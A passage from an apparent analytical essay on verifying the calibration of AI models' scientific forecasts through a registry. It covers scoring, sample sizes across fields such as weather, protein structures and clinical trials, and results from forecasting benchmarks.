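3. They get the results directly from the laboratories.
4. At least two reviewers calculate the scores separately, using the public scoring rule, and score the benchmark on the same questions. A public model may refuse to answer hazardous questions, in which case they use the base rate from earlier experiments.
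5. They publish the number of forecasts, the average scores of the model and the benchmark, and how many events happened at each level of probability.

The reviewers should report the score for closed forecasts separately as well as in the overall total. If 900 open forecasts have an average score of 0.15 and 100 closed ones average 0.35, the combined average is 0.17, which looks good. But the closed score is much worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, so the model is unreliable on the questions where mistakes may do the most harm. Combined figures have hidden bad results in medicine too. According to *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, 23 of the 74 older antidepressant trials appeared only in articles that combined several trials. Readers could find the individual result on the original main question for just 22% of the trials published this way.

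Very detailed totals can reveal individual forecasts, however. If the reviewers publish a total of 6.00 for 40 forecasts and 6.04 for 41, the new forecast scored 0.04, so it must have been 80% for an event that happened or 20% for one that did not. The reviewers can avoid this by releasing totals on fixed dates and only for groups of, say, at least 20 new forecasts.

Cryptography could replace part of the reviewers' work. A custodian could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its sealed forecasts have a certain average score, if the laboratories have published or sealed the results. The proof involves only subtraction, squaring and addition, so it would need far less computing than a proof that a large model produced the forecasts. But it could not show that the results were correct or that the forecasts were too dangerous to publish.

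Outsiders would still have to trust that the reviewers are honest and independent of the custodian, which is harder if the custodian chooses or pays them. They would also have to trust the laboratories, because few others could safely or legally repeat a hazardous experiment. A second panel could rescore a random sample of the forecasts, and the registry could open old ones once they are no longer dangerous. Anyone who doesn't trust these arrangements can still use the range from 0.135 to 0.235, which depends only on the forecasts everyone can see.

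## Which sciences settle predictions fast enough

OpenAI replaced GPT-Rosalind with a newer version every few months in 2026, so a registry has to collect its evidence within months to judge the version customers are using. Detecting moderate overconfidence or a modest lead over a benchmark takes about 300 independent predictions. Some fields can supply that many in a few weeks, but others would need more than a human lifetime.

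Three features of a field determine the time: how long each answer takes, how many answers arrive in a year, and how closely the outcomes are related. They combine into a rough estimate:

time to a verdict = w + 300 × d / n

Here w is the waiting time, n is the number of predictions settled per year, and d is the factor by which related outcomes raise the number of predictions needed. For groups of m outcomes with a correlation of ρ, d = 1 + (m − 1)ρ. How far people can trust the record also depends on who learns the outcome first and whether everyone can agree on what happened.

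| Field | Wait | Settled per year | How related | Who knows first | Clear-cut? | Time to about 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, 3–4 weeks ahead | 4–5 weeks | 52 world maps per variable | strongly, across places and weeks | almost everyone at once | yes | 5 months |
| Protein structures with bound molecules | 4 days | 4,700 | moderately | the laboratory, often months ahead | mostly | 10 weeks |
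| Assays at 20 laboratories | 1 month | 2,400 | moderately, within a batch | the laboratory | yes, with a fixed threshold | 5 months |
| Machine-learning runs from 20 groups | days | 5,200 | moderately, within a group | whoever runs the code | yes | 6 weeks |
| Influenza admissions | 1–4 weeks | 1,500 | strongly | hospitals | after revisions | 10 seasons |
| Protein function | months | hundreds or more per round | moderately | the laboratory | only if confirmed | a year or more |
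| Social-science trials | 2–8 months | 300 outcomes from 100 trials | strongly, within a trial | the research team | yes, with a plan | 2–3 years |
| Clinical trials about to report | up to 3 months | 450 | weakly | the sponsor | usually | under a year |
| Clinical trials yet to start | 3 years or more | 450 | weakly | the sponsor | usually | 4 years or more |
| 30-year climate averages | 30 years | one per 30 years | strongly | everyone | yes | 9,000 years |
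| Disasters with a 1% yearly chance, at 100 sites | 1 year | 100 | varies | everyone | usually | 3 years, but 10 to tell 1% from 2% |

These times depend on assumed correlations and on assumed numbers of laboratories, research groups and social-science trials. Several of the times could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### Weather and its thousands of grid points

A forecast of tomorrow's rain can be checked tomorrow. Teams in the AI Weather Quest have the harder task of forecasting the weather three and four weeks ahead. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run this contest since August 2025 and counted more than 45 teams in the contest's first year. Each week, teams forecast temperature, rainfall and air pressure across the globe for days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32. For each place, they give the probability that the week's value will fall in each of five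 ranges. The ranges are based on twenty years of past weather and set so that each has a 20% chance.

The contest uses the ranked probability score, which gives partial credit for a near miss. Suppose a team gives the five temperature ranges, from coldest to warmest, probabilities of 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 30%, and the week's temperature falls in the fourth. The running totals are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1 for the forecast, and 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 for the outcome. The score is the sum of the squared gaps between them, 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0 = 0.30. A lower score is better. Each squared gap is the Brier score for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the temperature was in one of the two coldest ranges, so the total is a proper score.

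A benchmark forecast that gives every range 20% would score 0.60 on the same week. ECMWF's *Evaluation System* explains that the leaderboard shows skill, the improvement on this benchmark, which here is 1 − 0.30/0.60 = 0.5. A perfect forecast gets 1 and the benchmark gets 0. If the week had fallen in the coldest range, the team would have scored 1.90 against the benchmark's 1.20, for a skill of −0.58.

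ECMWF asks for forecasts on a grid with a spacing of 1.5 degrees, which has about 29,000 points. Outcomes at nearby points are related, so one week's pressure map holds less evidence than 29,000 independent outcomes, which would be enough for almost a hundred verdicts. Neighbouring points on the equator are about 170 km apart, and a single area of high pressure can cover a thousand kilometres or more. A forecast that puts it in the wrong place is wrong at dozens of points for the same reason. Near the North Pole, one row of the grid has 240 points about 4 km apart. ECMWF weights each point by area, which stops the polar rows from dominating the average but does not make the outcomes less related.

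Suppose the errors at two points have an average correlation of only 0.02, because most pairs of points are far apart. The effective sample size is then

29,000 / (1 + 28,999 × 0.02) ≈ 50.

A grid twice as fine would have four times as many points and still be worth about 50 independent predictions.

Forecasts from successive weeks are also related. Days 26 to 32 of one forecast are days 19 to 25 of the next, so the contest scores the same weather twice, and patterns such as El Niño last for months. If errors one week apart have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further week, three weeks of forecasts carry about as much information as one independent week. The contest would then yield about 17 independent predictions a week and reach 300 in 18 weeks, after a month's wait for the first results.

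Checking every point separately can also miss a fault in the map as a whole. Suppose two neighbouring towns each have a 50% chance of rain, and it always rains in both or neither. A model that gives each town 50% but treats them as unrelated is perfectly calibrated for each town, but it puts the chance that both stay dry at 25% when the true chance is 50%. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, point out that weather centres rarely check calibration beyond individual locations.

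They suggest reducing each map to a simple number, such as its average or how much it varies from place to place. Weather centres usually issue an ensemble, which is a set of possible maps. If the ensemble is calibrated, the real map's number is equally likely to have any rank among the ensemble's numbers. Each real map then supplies one rank per number, however many grid points it has, and an e-value can test the ranks as they arrive.

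Weather also suits a registry because no laboratory holds the answer in private. ECMWF calculates the official outcomes and also enters its own team, but it publishes the scoring code and data, so anyone can repeat the calculation. A team appears in the rankings for a 13-week period only if it submits forecasts every week with the same model. However, a team may enter several models and is ranked by its best one, so luck can inflate the result.

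### Weekly protein structures

CAMEO can test predictions within days because the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of molecular structures, lists the sequences of new entries on Saturday and releases their structures on Wednesday. Since 2012, CAMEO has sent sequences to prediction programs between those two days and compared the predictions with the structures as soon as the structures appear. In 2021, *Continuous Automated Model EvaluatiOn (CAMEO)* described a set of 20 targets a week. *Beyond Single Chains* (Robin, Škrinjar and colleagues, 2025) reports 12,205 targets in 76 weeks, or about 160 a week.

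CAMEO measures the accuracy of predicted shapes, so a calibration test also needs a probability for each prediction. More than half of the targets (6,833) involve a ligand, a small molecule attached to the protein, in a new setting. CAMEO counts a ligand prediction as a success if it is within 0.2 nanometres of the real position, by a standard measure of average distance. A custodian could submit its model's prediction with the probability that it will succeed, and the registry could score that probability on Wednesday.

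These questions are uncertain enough to be informative. AlphaFold 3, which CAMEO runs as one of its benchmarks, succeeded on only about 40% of drug-like ligands. Robin and colleagues note that this is well below its published result on PoseBusters, a fixed set of test structures. It did much worse on ligands unlike those in its training data.

About 90 ligand targets arrive each week. CAMEO groups similar sequences to avoid repetition, but a laboratory may still release the same protein with several different ligands. If the targets came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, they would be equivalent to about 32 independent predictions a week, and reaching the equivalent of 300 would take just over nine weeks.

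CAMEO also encourages developers to keep old versions of their programs running beside the new ones. Both versions then predict the same targets, which makes it easier to tell whether an update has changed the model's calibration.

The main weakness is that the laboratory that solved a structure may have known it for months, so a custodian that works with many structural biologists could have seen some of the answers. A registry should therefore exclude targets from the custodian's partners and search for preprints that describe the structures.

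### Assays and experiments on a computer

An assay is a standard laboratory test, such as the heat test for variant 17. The test takes a day or two, but the laboratory must first order the gene and produce the protein, so about a month is a reasonable allowance. A registry with 20 laboratories, each testing ten variants a month, would settle 200 predictions a month. With a correlation of 0.2 within each laboratory, those 200 provide as much information as 71 independent predictions. Reaching the equivalent of 300 independent predictions would therefore take a little over four months, plus the first month's wait.

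Machine-learning experiments are quicker. The restricted model might predict whether a change to a training method will reduce a small model's errors on a fixed test, averaged over five runs with different random starting points. The answer may take a few hours. If 20 research groups each supplied five such questions a week, with the same correlation of 0.2 within a group, the registry would gain the equivalent of about 56 independent predictions a week and would need less than six weeks.

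This speed also makes cheating easier. If forecasts are due within a day, no one has time to make and test an enzyme, but a custodian with a large computing cluster could run a whole machine-learning experiment overnight and register the result as the model's forecast. To prevent this, the registry would have to allow only minutes for the forecast, run the model on a neutral host, or choose experiments too large to finish before the deadline.

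Predictions about mathematical problems can settle almost as quickly, as *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) shows. On 12 August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving, and gave each a probability of success between 50% and 99%. The same family of models then worked on all 100 until 1 September, so every forecast had a deadline of less than three weeks.

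Eight of the 100 problems already had solutions when the model gave its probabilities. The model had solved two of them while making the list, and people had solved the other six. Solutions to three more appeared elsewhere after the forecasts. Researchers have since checked the model's proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each step, so the solutions are not in doubt. The design has a basic weakness as a calibration test because the same model family chose the questions, made the forecasts and produced the outcomes. The number of problems it solves by a deadline also depends on how much computing power it gets. A registry could avoid this by asking whether a conjecture is true instead of whether the model will prove it, but then many questions might stay open for years.

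A computer can often check a mathematical result at once and at almost no cost, whereas a biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative (Fang, Li and colleagues, *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, 2026).

### Influenza, protein function and social science

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs FluSight, a contest in which teams forecast weekly hospital admissions for influenza up to three weeks ahead in each of the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico. A season of about 28 weeks provides almost 1,500 outcomes, and teams forecast each one several times as it approaches.

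States share much of a flu season. If the epidemic peaks two weeks earlier than a model predicts, the model will be wrong in most states at once. If the errors in any two states in the same week have a correlation of 0.3, the week's 52 outcomes carry about as much information as three independent ones. If errors also persist from week to week, as in the weather example, the whole season is equivalent to about 30 independent outcomes. Reaching 300 would take ten seasons, even though each forecast settles within a month. Hospitals also correct their counts later, so a registry has to specify in advance which day's figures it will use.

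CAFA, the Critical Assessment of Function Annotation, has tested predictions of protein function since 2010. Teams predict what proteins do, and the organisers then wait for new experimental findings to accumulate in public databases. A finding can confirm a predicted function, but the lack of one doesn't necessarily refute it, because researchers may not have tested for that function.

Suppose a model gives an 80% chance to each of 100 possible functions, and 80 of them are real. If laboratories test only 30 of the 100 before the round ends, they will confirm about 24. If the registry counted the other 76 as failures, it would record a 24% success rate for predictions given 80%, even though the model was right. Counting only the tested functions would only partly fix this, because laboratories mostly test functions they expect to find and seldom publish failures. If the registry could solve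 this problem, a round with 840 newly studied proteins, in related groups of ten, would provide as much evidence as 300 independent predictions.

Trials in social science give clearer answers, provided the researchers state beforehand what they will measure. The waits are also tolerable, as the Prediction Tournament plans to score entries between two and eight months after its deadline. But a trial may report several related outcomes for the same people, such as the attendance, test scores and behaviour of children in a school programme. If each trial has three outcomes with a correlation of 0.5 between them, the three count as only one and a half independent outcomes. A registry that settled 100 such trials a year would then need two years, plus the initial wait, to collect the equivalent of 300 independent outcomes.

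### Clinical trials and inClinico's forecasts

A clinical trial can take years, but so many are under way that new results appear constantly. *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that invites forecasts of drug trial results in four rounds a year. Most questions ask whether patients on the treatment will do significantly better than the comparison group on a stated measure. Sponsors register these measures before a trial starts, so writing the questions doesn't require knowing the results.

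The platform's first two test sets contain 314 and 240 different trials. No trial in the first set had public results before 31 January 2025, and none in the second had them before 31 August 2025. The platform had collected both sets by April 2026, so 554 trials settled in under 15 months. At that pace, 300 questions, each on a different trial, would settle in about eight months. The first live round took forecasts until 31 May 2026, with scores due in September.

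These forecasts come late in a trial. A company deciding whether to start a trial needs a forecast several years before the result, and a registry that tested those forecasts would have to wait just as long. By then, the custodian would probably have replaced the model several times.

Trial results also tend to leak. A sponsor may mention a result in a financial statement or at a conference years before the official entry appears. Wang and colleagues built an automated search for such early reports, then checked 50 trials by hand, reading more than 200 web pages for each. They found no early reports for 49 of them. They dropped the other trial because its lead investigator had posted a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn that seemed to show partial results. Even a thorough public search can't reveal what a sponsor told its partners in private.

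The platform's published results are percentages of correct answers and related measures, which do not test calibration. They do show that the task is hard. Simple statistical methods trained on past trials sometimes did better than language models.

InClinico is a longer-running attempt by Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to discover drugs. It was built to predict whether a drug will move from phase II, the first serious test of whether it works, to the large trials of phase III. The system combines scores for the drug's biological target, the trial's design and the rules for admitting patients. Its developers, led by Alex Aliper, trained it on 55,653 phase II trials and published their evaluation in *Clinical Pharmacology & Therapeutics* in 2023.

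inClinico's developers first trained its models on trials from 1995 to 2017 and tested them on results from 2018 to 2021. *AI-Powered inClinico Aims To Solve The Phase 2-To-3 Transition Problem* (Borfitz, 2023) reports an area under the curve of 0.88 for all trials and about 0.72 for drugs of a new kind. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. It shows only discrimination, so halving every probability would leave the 0.88 unchanged while ruining the calibration.

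Insilico also published forecasts in dated preprints from 2016. In 2022, it released forecasts for more than 40 ongoing phase II trials at small and medium-sized biotechnology companies. Aliper said that by August 2023, 14 of these trials had reported results and inClinico had predicted 11 correctly, or 79%. A virtual portfolio based on the forecasts gained 35% in nine months.

Accounts of this test differ. In *New AI tool InClinico predicts clinical trial outcomes with 79% accuracy* (Buntz, 2023), Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says there were 17 trials. But 11 correct forecasts out of 14 comes to 79%, and no whole number out of 17 does. Aliper judged the forecasts by the companies' stock prices, while Zhavoronkov listed three signs of success: good efficacy and safety results, the company's decision to proceed to phase III, and a brief rise in its share price. A drug can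 meet its goal and the company's shares can still fall because investors had hoped for more, so a registry would have to choose one of these criteria beforehand.

Zhavoronkov also said that the outcomes were public by August 2022. Insilico released the 40 forecasts that same year, so anyone relying on the record would need to check that each forecast appeared before its result.

Even if all 14 forecasts were early enough, they are weak evidence, because the true accuracy could be from 49% to 95%. Zhavoronkov put the failure rate in phase II at around 60%. If that applied to these trials, someone who predicted failure every time would get at least 11 of 14 right about 12% of the time. The selection was also narrow, because Insilico included only trials from companies with tradable options. Zhavoronkov estimated that the tool could usefully predict just 20–25% of trials.

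As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a later tally of the 40 forecasts. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, describes inClinico using the training data and performance reported in the original study. More than 25 of the forecasts were unsettled in August 2023, and most of those trials have probably finished since. Because the forecasts are dated, an outsider could look up the outcomes and finish scoring them.

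BioinvestGPT, a newer Danish start-up that simulates trials on virtual patients, has a still shorter record. It gave Reuters its analyses of several prominent trials in July 2026. By early October it had been right about five of the six trials with results, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. Sending forecasts to a news agency fixes their date reasonably well, but readers cannot see the full list of trials or any probabilities, and six results are too few to establish calibration.

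### Climate and rare disasters

Climate scientists often describe a climate by its average over 30 years, to smooth out yearly differences. A forecast of the average for 2031 to 2060 will settle in 2061. Forecasts for 300 separate periods of that length would take 9,000 years to settle. Forecasting many regions helps only a little, because if a model underestimates global warming, its forecasts will be too low in most of them.

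Predictions about rare disasters are easier to pool when the disasters are local. Suppose a model gives each of 100 rivers a 1% chance of a severe flood in a given year, and the rivers are far enough apart to flood independently. The registry will settle 300 predictions in three years, but if the forecasts are right, only about three floods are expected. Telling a 1% risk from a 2% risk takes about 980 predictions, or about ten years, and longer if one storm can flood several of the rivers. Predictions about a disaster that threatens the whole world at once, such as a pandemic, can't be pooled this way because there are no separate sites to add.

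### Predicting an intermediate outcome

A registry in a slow field can use predictions about outcomes that happen sooner. A cancer trial might measure whether tumours shrink within three months, years before it can show whether patients live longer. Climate models can forecast next year's temperatures, and earthquake models can forecast moderate earthquakes instead of catastrophic ones.

The registry then tests only the first step in the model's reasoning. Suppose a model gives a certain kind of drug a 70% chance of shrinking tumours, and this is correct. The model also assumes that a drug prolongs life 90% of the time if it shrinks tumours and 10% of the time if it does not. Its forecast for longer life is therefore

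0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%.

If only half of the drugs that shrink tumours prolong life, the true chance that the drug prolongs life is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 38%. A thousand results on tumour size would make the model look perfectly calibrated without revealing its mistake about survival. A registry can reduce this risk by choosing intermediate outcomes whose link to the final one is well established from earlier trials. It should also register the final forecast at the same time, so that the forecast can be scored when the survival results arrive.

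### Using results that already exist

Laboratories have many unpublished results. If they supply the questions and withhold the answers until the custodian has sealed the model's forecasts, the registry can score the model the same day. CAMEO and OpenAI's Bio-Probe work in nearly this way. Bio-Probe obtained 21 results from seven academics. If each academic supplied three results, and results from the same person had a correlation of 0.2, a registry would need about 140 academics to get the equivalent of 300 independent predictions.

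This removes the wait, but the answers already exist and some may have reached the custodian.

The choice of results can also distort the record. Academics who want to make a test interesting may offer their surprising findings. Results left unpublished for years probably include a higher share of failures than a normal set of experiments. Either kind of result could make a model that is well calibrated on ordinary experiments look overconfident. It would be fairer to ask each laboratory for every experiment it finished in, say, the past three months, and draw the questions at random.

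### Paying for new experiments

The registry could also commission experiments purely to settle forecasts. This keeps the answers unknown until the forecasts are made and lets the registry choose how many questions to ask. Similarly, the organisers of the third round of CAFA worked with laboratories to test predictions in a fungus, a bacterium and fruit flies.

The heat test gives an idea of the cost. Suppose it costs $250 to make and test one enzyme variant, and each batch costs another $2,000 in staff and machine time. These are round figures for illustration, and real quotes could differ widely. Large batches spread the fixed cost over more variants, but their results are related, so each extra variant adds less information. If a batch costs F, each variant adds c, and results within a batch have a correlation of ρ, the cheapest batch size for a given amount of information is

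√[(F/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

With a correlation of 0.2, this is √(8 × 4), or between five and six. In batches of six, d is 2, so the registry needs 600 variants in 100 batches. The variants cost $150,000 and the batches $200,000, for a total of $350,000. Batches of 50 would raise the total to about $940,000, because the registry would need 3,240 variants, even though each would cost about $290 instead of $580.

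Ten laboratories, each running one batch a week, could finish the 100 batches in ten weeks once they had the first proteins. Several custodians could test their models on the same variants and share the cost. They should pay the laboratories through the registry, because a laboratory that depends on one custodian for its income may be reluctant to report results that embarrass that custodian.

A commissioned record is likely to favour experiments that are cheap, quick and safe. Customers may want the model to predict very different things, such as whether an enzyme will still work after a year in a factory or whether a gene therapy will reach the right cells in a patient. Since 300 heat tests cost $350,000, a registry might be able to afford several assays of that kind, but it could not afford 300 clinical trials.

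## Whether calibration on quick questions carries over to other questions

A laboratory that sees a model's good record on heat tests may want to ask it whether an enzyme will last a year in a factory. The laboratory is then assuming that a model calibrated on settled questions is also calibrated on unsettled ones. The assumption is correct if, at each stated probability, events of the new kind happen as often as events of the old kind did. Random selection makes this likely. If a registry picks 200 experiments at random from a list of 1,000, the model's calibration on those 200 is a fair guide to its calibration on the other 800. But questions that settled quickly are not a random selection, and a model can be well calibrated on one kind of question and badly calibrated on another, even when both concern the same discoveries.

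### How two faults can cancel

Suppose a model gives a 70% chance of success to each of 200 tests. Half are heat tests on enzymes, and 85 of those 100 succeed. The other half test whether a gene therapy reaches the right cells in mice, and 55 succeed. The model looks perfectly calibrated overall because 140 of the 200 tests succeed, or 70%, but its forecasts are 15 points too low for enzymes and 15 points too high for gene therapies.

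The frequency h in a combined record is an average over the kinds of question in it:

h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

Here w₁ is the first kind's share of the forecasts at that probability, and h₁ is how often events of that kind happened. In the example, 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.70. If a customer asks nine gene-therapy questions for every enzyme question, events to which the same model gives a 70% chance will happen only 58% of the time (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.55).

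Testing the subsets separately, as Dawid suggested, would expose both faults. Dawid and Vovk's z is 0 for the whole record, but 3.3 for the enzyme predictions and −3.3 for the gene-therapy predictions. However, testers can check only the kinds of question that already have answers. If the gene-therapy results took five years, the registry would have only the enzyme results until then, and testing those could not reveal the fault in the gene-therapy predictions.

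Differences in how quickly questions settle can also distort a record within one kind of question. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening before the end of 2030. A question can settle as "yes" as soon as the event happens, but it can't settle as "no" until 2031. If ten of the events happen in the first year, the registry will have ten settled questions at 30%, all with the answer "yes". The registry can avoid this by scoring every question only at its deadline, even if the answer came early.

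### General questions about current events

Most evidence about AI forecasting comes from general questions that settle within months. In its FutureEval tournaments, Metaculus compares AI bots with ten professional forecasters. The spring 2026 questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so the bots could not copy them.

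The best bots have almost caught up with the professionals. A team of bots trailed them by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the gap had shrunk to 0.26, which could easily be due to luck. Four of the ten professionals still outranked every individual bot. In the spring round, the bot team did better than the professionals on numeric questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, but only 21 questions were numeric and 9 multiple-choice, so the difference may be due to luck.

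ForecastBench (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its dataset questions ask about regularly updated figures, such as share prices or the number of protests in a country, and its market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In the first results, superforecasters clearly beat the best language model. By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

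The institute, which runs ForecastBench, acknowledges that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, though they normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, but its objection to the old human data is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

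Good Judgment also objects that ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price, and this objection matters more for a gated predictor. It cites an earlier finding by the institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten those prices, after allowing for the number of tests. A system that follows well-informed prices can be calibrated on hundreds of subjects without understanding any of them. Following prices would not help it predict whether variant 17 will survive an hour at 60 °C, because no market prices that question.

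### Predicting scientific results

The results are much worse for questions about experiments. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 405 tasks based on physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. Each task describes an experiment, and the model has to say what the researchers found by choosing an option, giving a number or explaining the result in words. The models answered correctly 14–26% of the time, and human experts in the relevant subfields did so about 20% of the time.

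The experts were much better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. Both groups rated each question from 1 (impossible to answer without running the experiment) to 5 (very feasible). The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated lowest to about 80% on those they rated highest. The models' accuracy was about 20% regardless of their feasibility ratings or their confidence in their answers.

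These ratings are not probabilities, so strictly speaking they cannot show whether a model is calibrated, but they do show that its confidence carried almost no information about which predictions were right. A user could read every rating as a 20% chance of being right. That would make the ratings perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing which predictions to act on. The experts' ratings were more useful even for judging the models, which were more accurate on questions the experts considered predictable.

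The best evidence that calibration may not carry over comes from *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested GPT-5.4, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek R1 on CUSP, which uses 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. Some questions ask whether an advance will happen by a certain date, and others ask which of four approaches will achieve it. Models also had to propose an approach and predict when the advance would appear.

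GPT-5.4 picked the right approach 79% of the time for advances made after its training data ended. Its stated confidence was also well calibrated on these questions, with an average gap of about 3 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. But when asked whether an advance would happen, it was right only 49% of the time, no better than chance. On those questions, the average gap was between 16 and 31 points for all six models. A registry that had scored GPT-5.4 only on choosing an approach would have given users false confidence in the model's forecasts of whether the same advances would happen.

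On questions about whether 100 advances in AI would happen, people with the same background information as GPT-4o were right 73% of the time, against 52.5% for the model, so the questions were not impossible. However, the organisers recruited these people after many of the advances had been published, and could only ask them to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o was also one of the oldest models in the study.

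SciPredict and CUSP both use published results, so models may have seen the answers in training, and researchers are more likely to publish experiments that worked. CUSP also has a small set of live questions, but Wu and colleagues have not used them to measure accuracy. One of these questions was when an AI agent would reach 83% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use. An agent did so in May 2026, earlier than any of the models had predicted.

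### When the test changes the base rate

Some of the models' poor calibration may come from how researchers choose the questions. Wu and colleagues used real findings to write questions whose correct answer was "yes" and altered versions of those findings to write questions whose correct answer was "no". In one example, GPT-5.4 gave low odds that a real finding about opioid drugs would appear by December 2025, because such a specific result was unlikely to appear by any given date. That reasoning is sensible for specific predictions in general, since most never come true, but it works poorly on a test based on published papers.

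*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, October 2026) tests newer models on EDB-Bio, which has the same problem. EDB-Bio covers the effects of drugs on genes, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and links between genetic variants and human traits. A model reads up to 16 related experimental results and gives the probability that a hypothesis is true. Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol would rate the true one higher about three times in four. But their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%, largely because their probabilities were too low.

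Igoe and colleagues selected the hypotheses so that half were true, although the original data were unbalanced. Suppose 10% of such hypotheses are true in practice, and a model correctly gives one of them a 20% chance. If the researchers keep all the true hypotheses but only one in nine of the false ones, half of those remaining are true. The odds on each hypothesis become nine times higher, so the 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) becomes 69% (9 to 4). A model that still gives 20% will look badly calibrated on the test, even though its forecast was right for the original hypotheses.

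Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but made them worse at separating true hypotheses from false ones. Training with proper scoring rules worked better. Igoe and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3, an open model, this way. The best calibrated version had an average calibration gap of about 3 percentage points, and another had a Brier score of 0.177.

They also tested whether these gains carry over by training a model on two of the three areas of biology and testing it on the third. Its calibration carried over, but its discrimination did not. This is encouraging for users who mainly need calibrated probabilities, but all three areas had a base rate of 50%. A model with little information about the third area could therefore stay calibrated by keeping its forecasts close to 50%. A stronger test would use areas with different base rates and withhold those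 rates from the model.

It is hard to say how much newer models have improved. In CUSP, GPT-5.4 chose the right approach 79% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4o, but its accuracy on whether an advance would happen was 49%, compared with 52% for GPT-4o. EDB-Bio shows that more recent models can rank hypotheses fairly well and still give poorly calibrated probabilities. SciPredict and CUSP did not include models released in the second half of 2026, so today's best models may do better on both.

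Making AI systems check their predictions against quick results does not necessarily improve their work. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote programs to find short patterns in DNA. The agents had to predict a program's score before each test and compare the prediction with the result afterwards. In an experiment Smith registered in advance, seven of ten versions of this loop did no better than sampling separate attempts from the same model with the same prompt. The full procedure did worse than such sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens. These results concern the quality of the programs, so they do not show whether the agents' predictions were calibrated.

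### A replication contest with a changing base rate

The Center for Open Science, an American nonprofit, ran a contest that shows how calibration can worsen when the questions change. Teams used automated methods to predict whether published findings would replicate, meaning researchers would find the same effect in new data. After each round, the organisers released the outcomes so teams could use them for training.

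| Round | Findings | Share that replicated | Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | Gap in replication rate between top-rated and bottom-rated fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

In the first round, about half the findings replicated, regardless of the probability the teams had given them. The Center for Open Science reported that calibration and discrimination both improved greatly in the second round. In the third round, calibration worsened, and findings with the highest forecasts replicated much less often than the teams expected. The teams could still separate strong findings from weak ones, though slightly less well.

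The Center for Open Science suggests that teams may have expected a replication rate similar to that of earlier rounds. The third round also drew its findings from a project on health behaviour, while the first two used a broader programme in the social and behavioural sciences. A team that relied on the earlier replication rate would therefore have been too optimistic.

The lower base rate explains only part of the decline. Making every forecast nine points too high would add only 0.09², or about 0.008, to the Brier score. The drop could also be luck. A forecaster who gave all 41 findings a 55% chance would have expected about 23 to replicate, and 19 did (z = −1.1). The published comparison uses each team's best set of predictions, chosen after the results were known, so typical entries probably did worse in all three rounds.

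### Questions that begin with "if"

Customers often want to know what would happen if they took a particular action. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. An example of a conditional question is how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won the next election. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at such questions. The institute was working on a new test.

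Small errors in ordinary probabilities can become large errors in conditional ones. The probability of B if A happens is

P(B if A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

Suppose A has a 10% chance of happening and there is a 5% chance that both A and B happen, so B has a 50% chance if A happens. If a model correctly gives A a 10% chance but gives both happening an 8% chance, its forecast for both is only three points too high. The forecast this implies for B if A happens is 80%, which is 30 points too high.

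Conditional forecasts also take longer to test, because a registry can score them only if the condition comes true. If that happens one time in five, the registry needs about 430 forecasts to get the 86 required to distinguish 90% from 80%.

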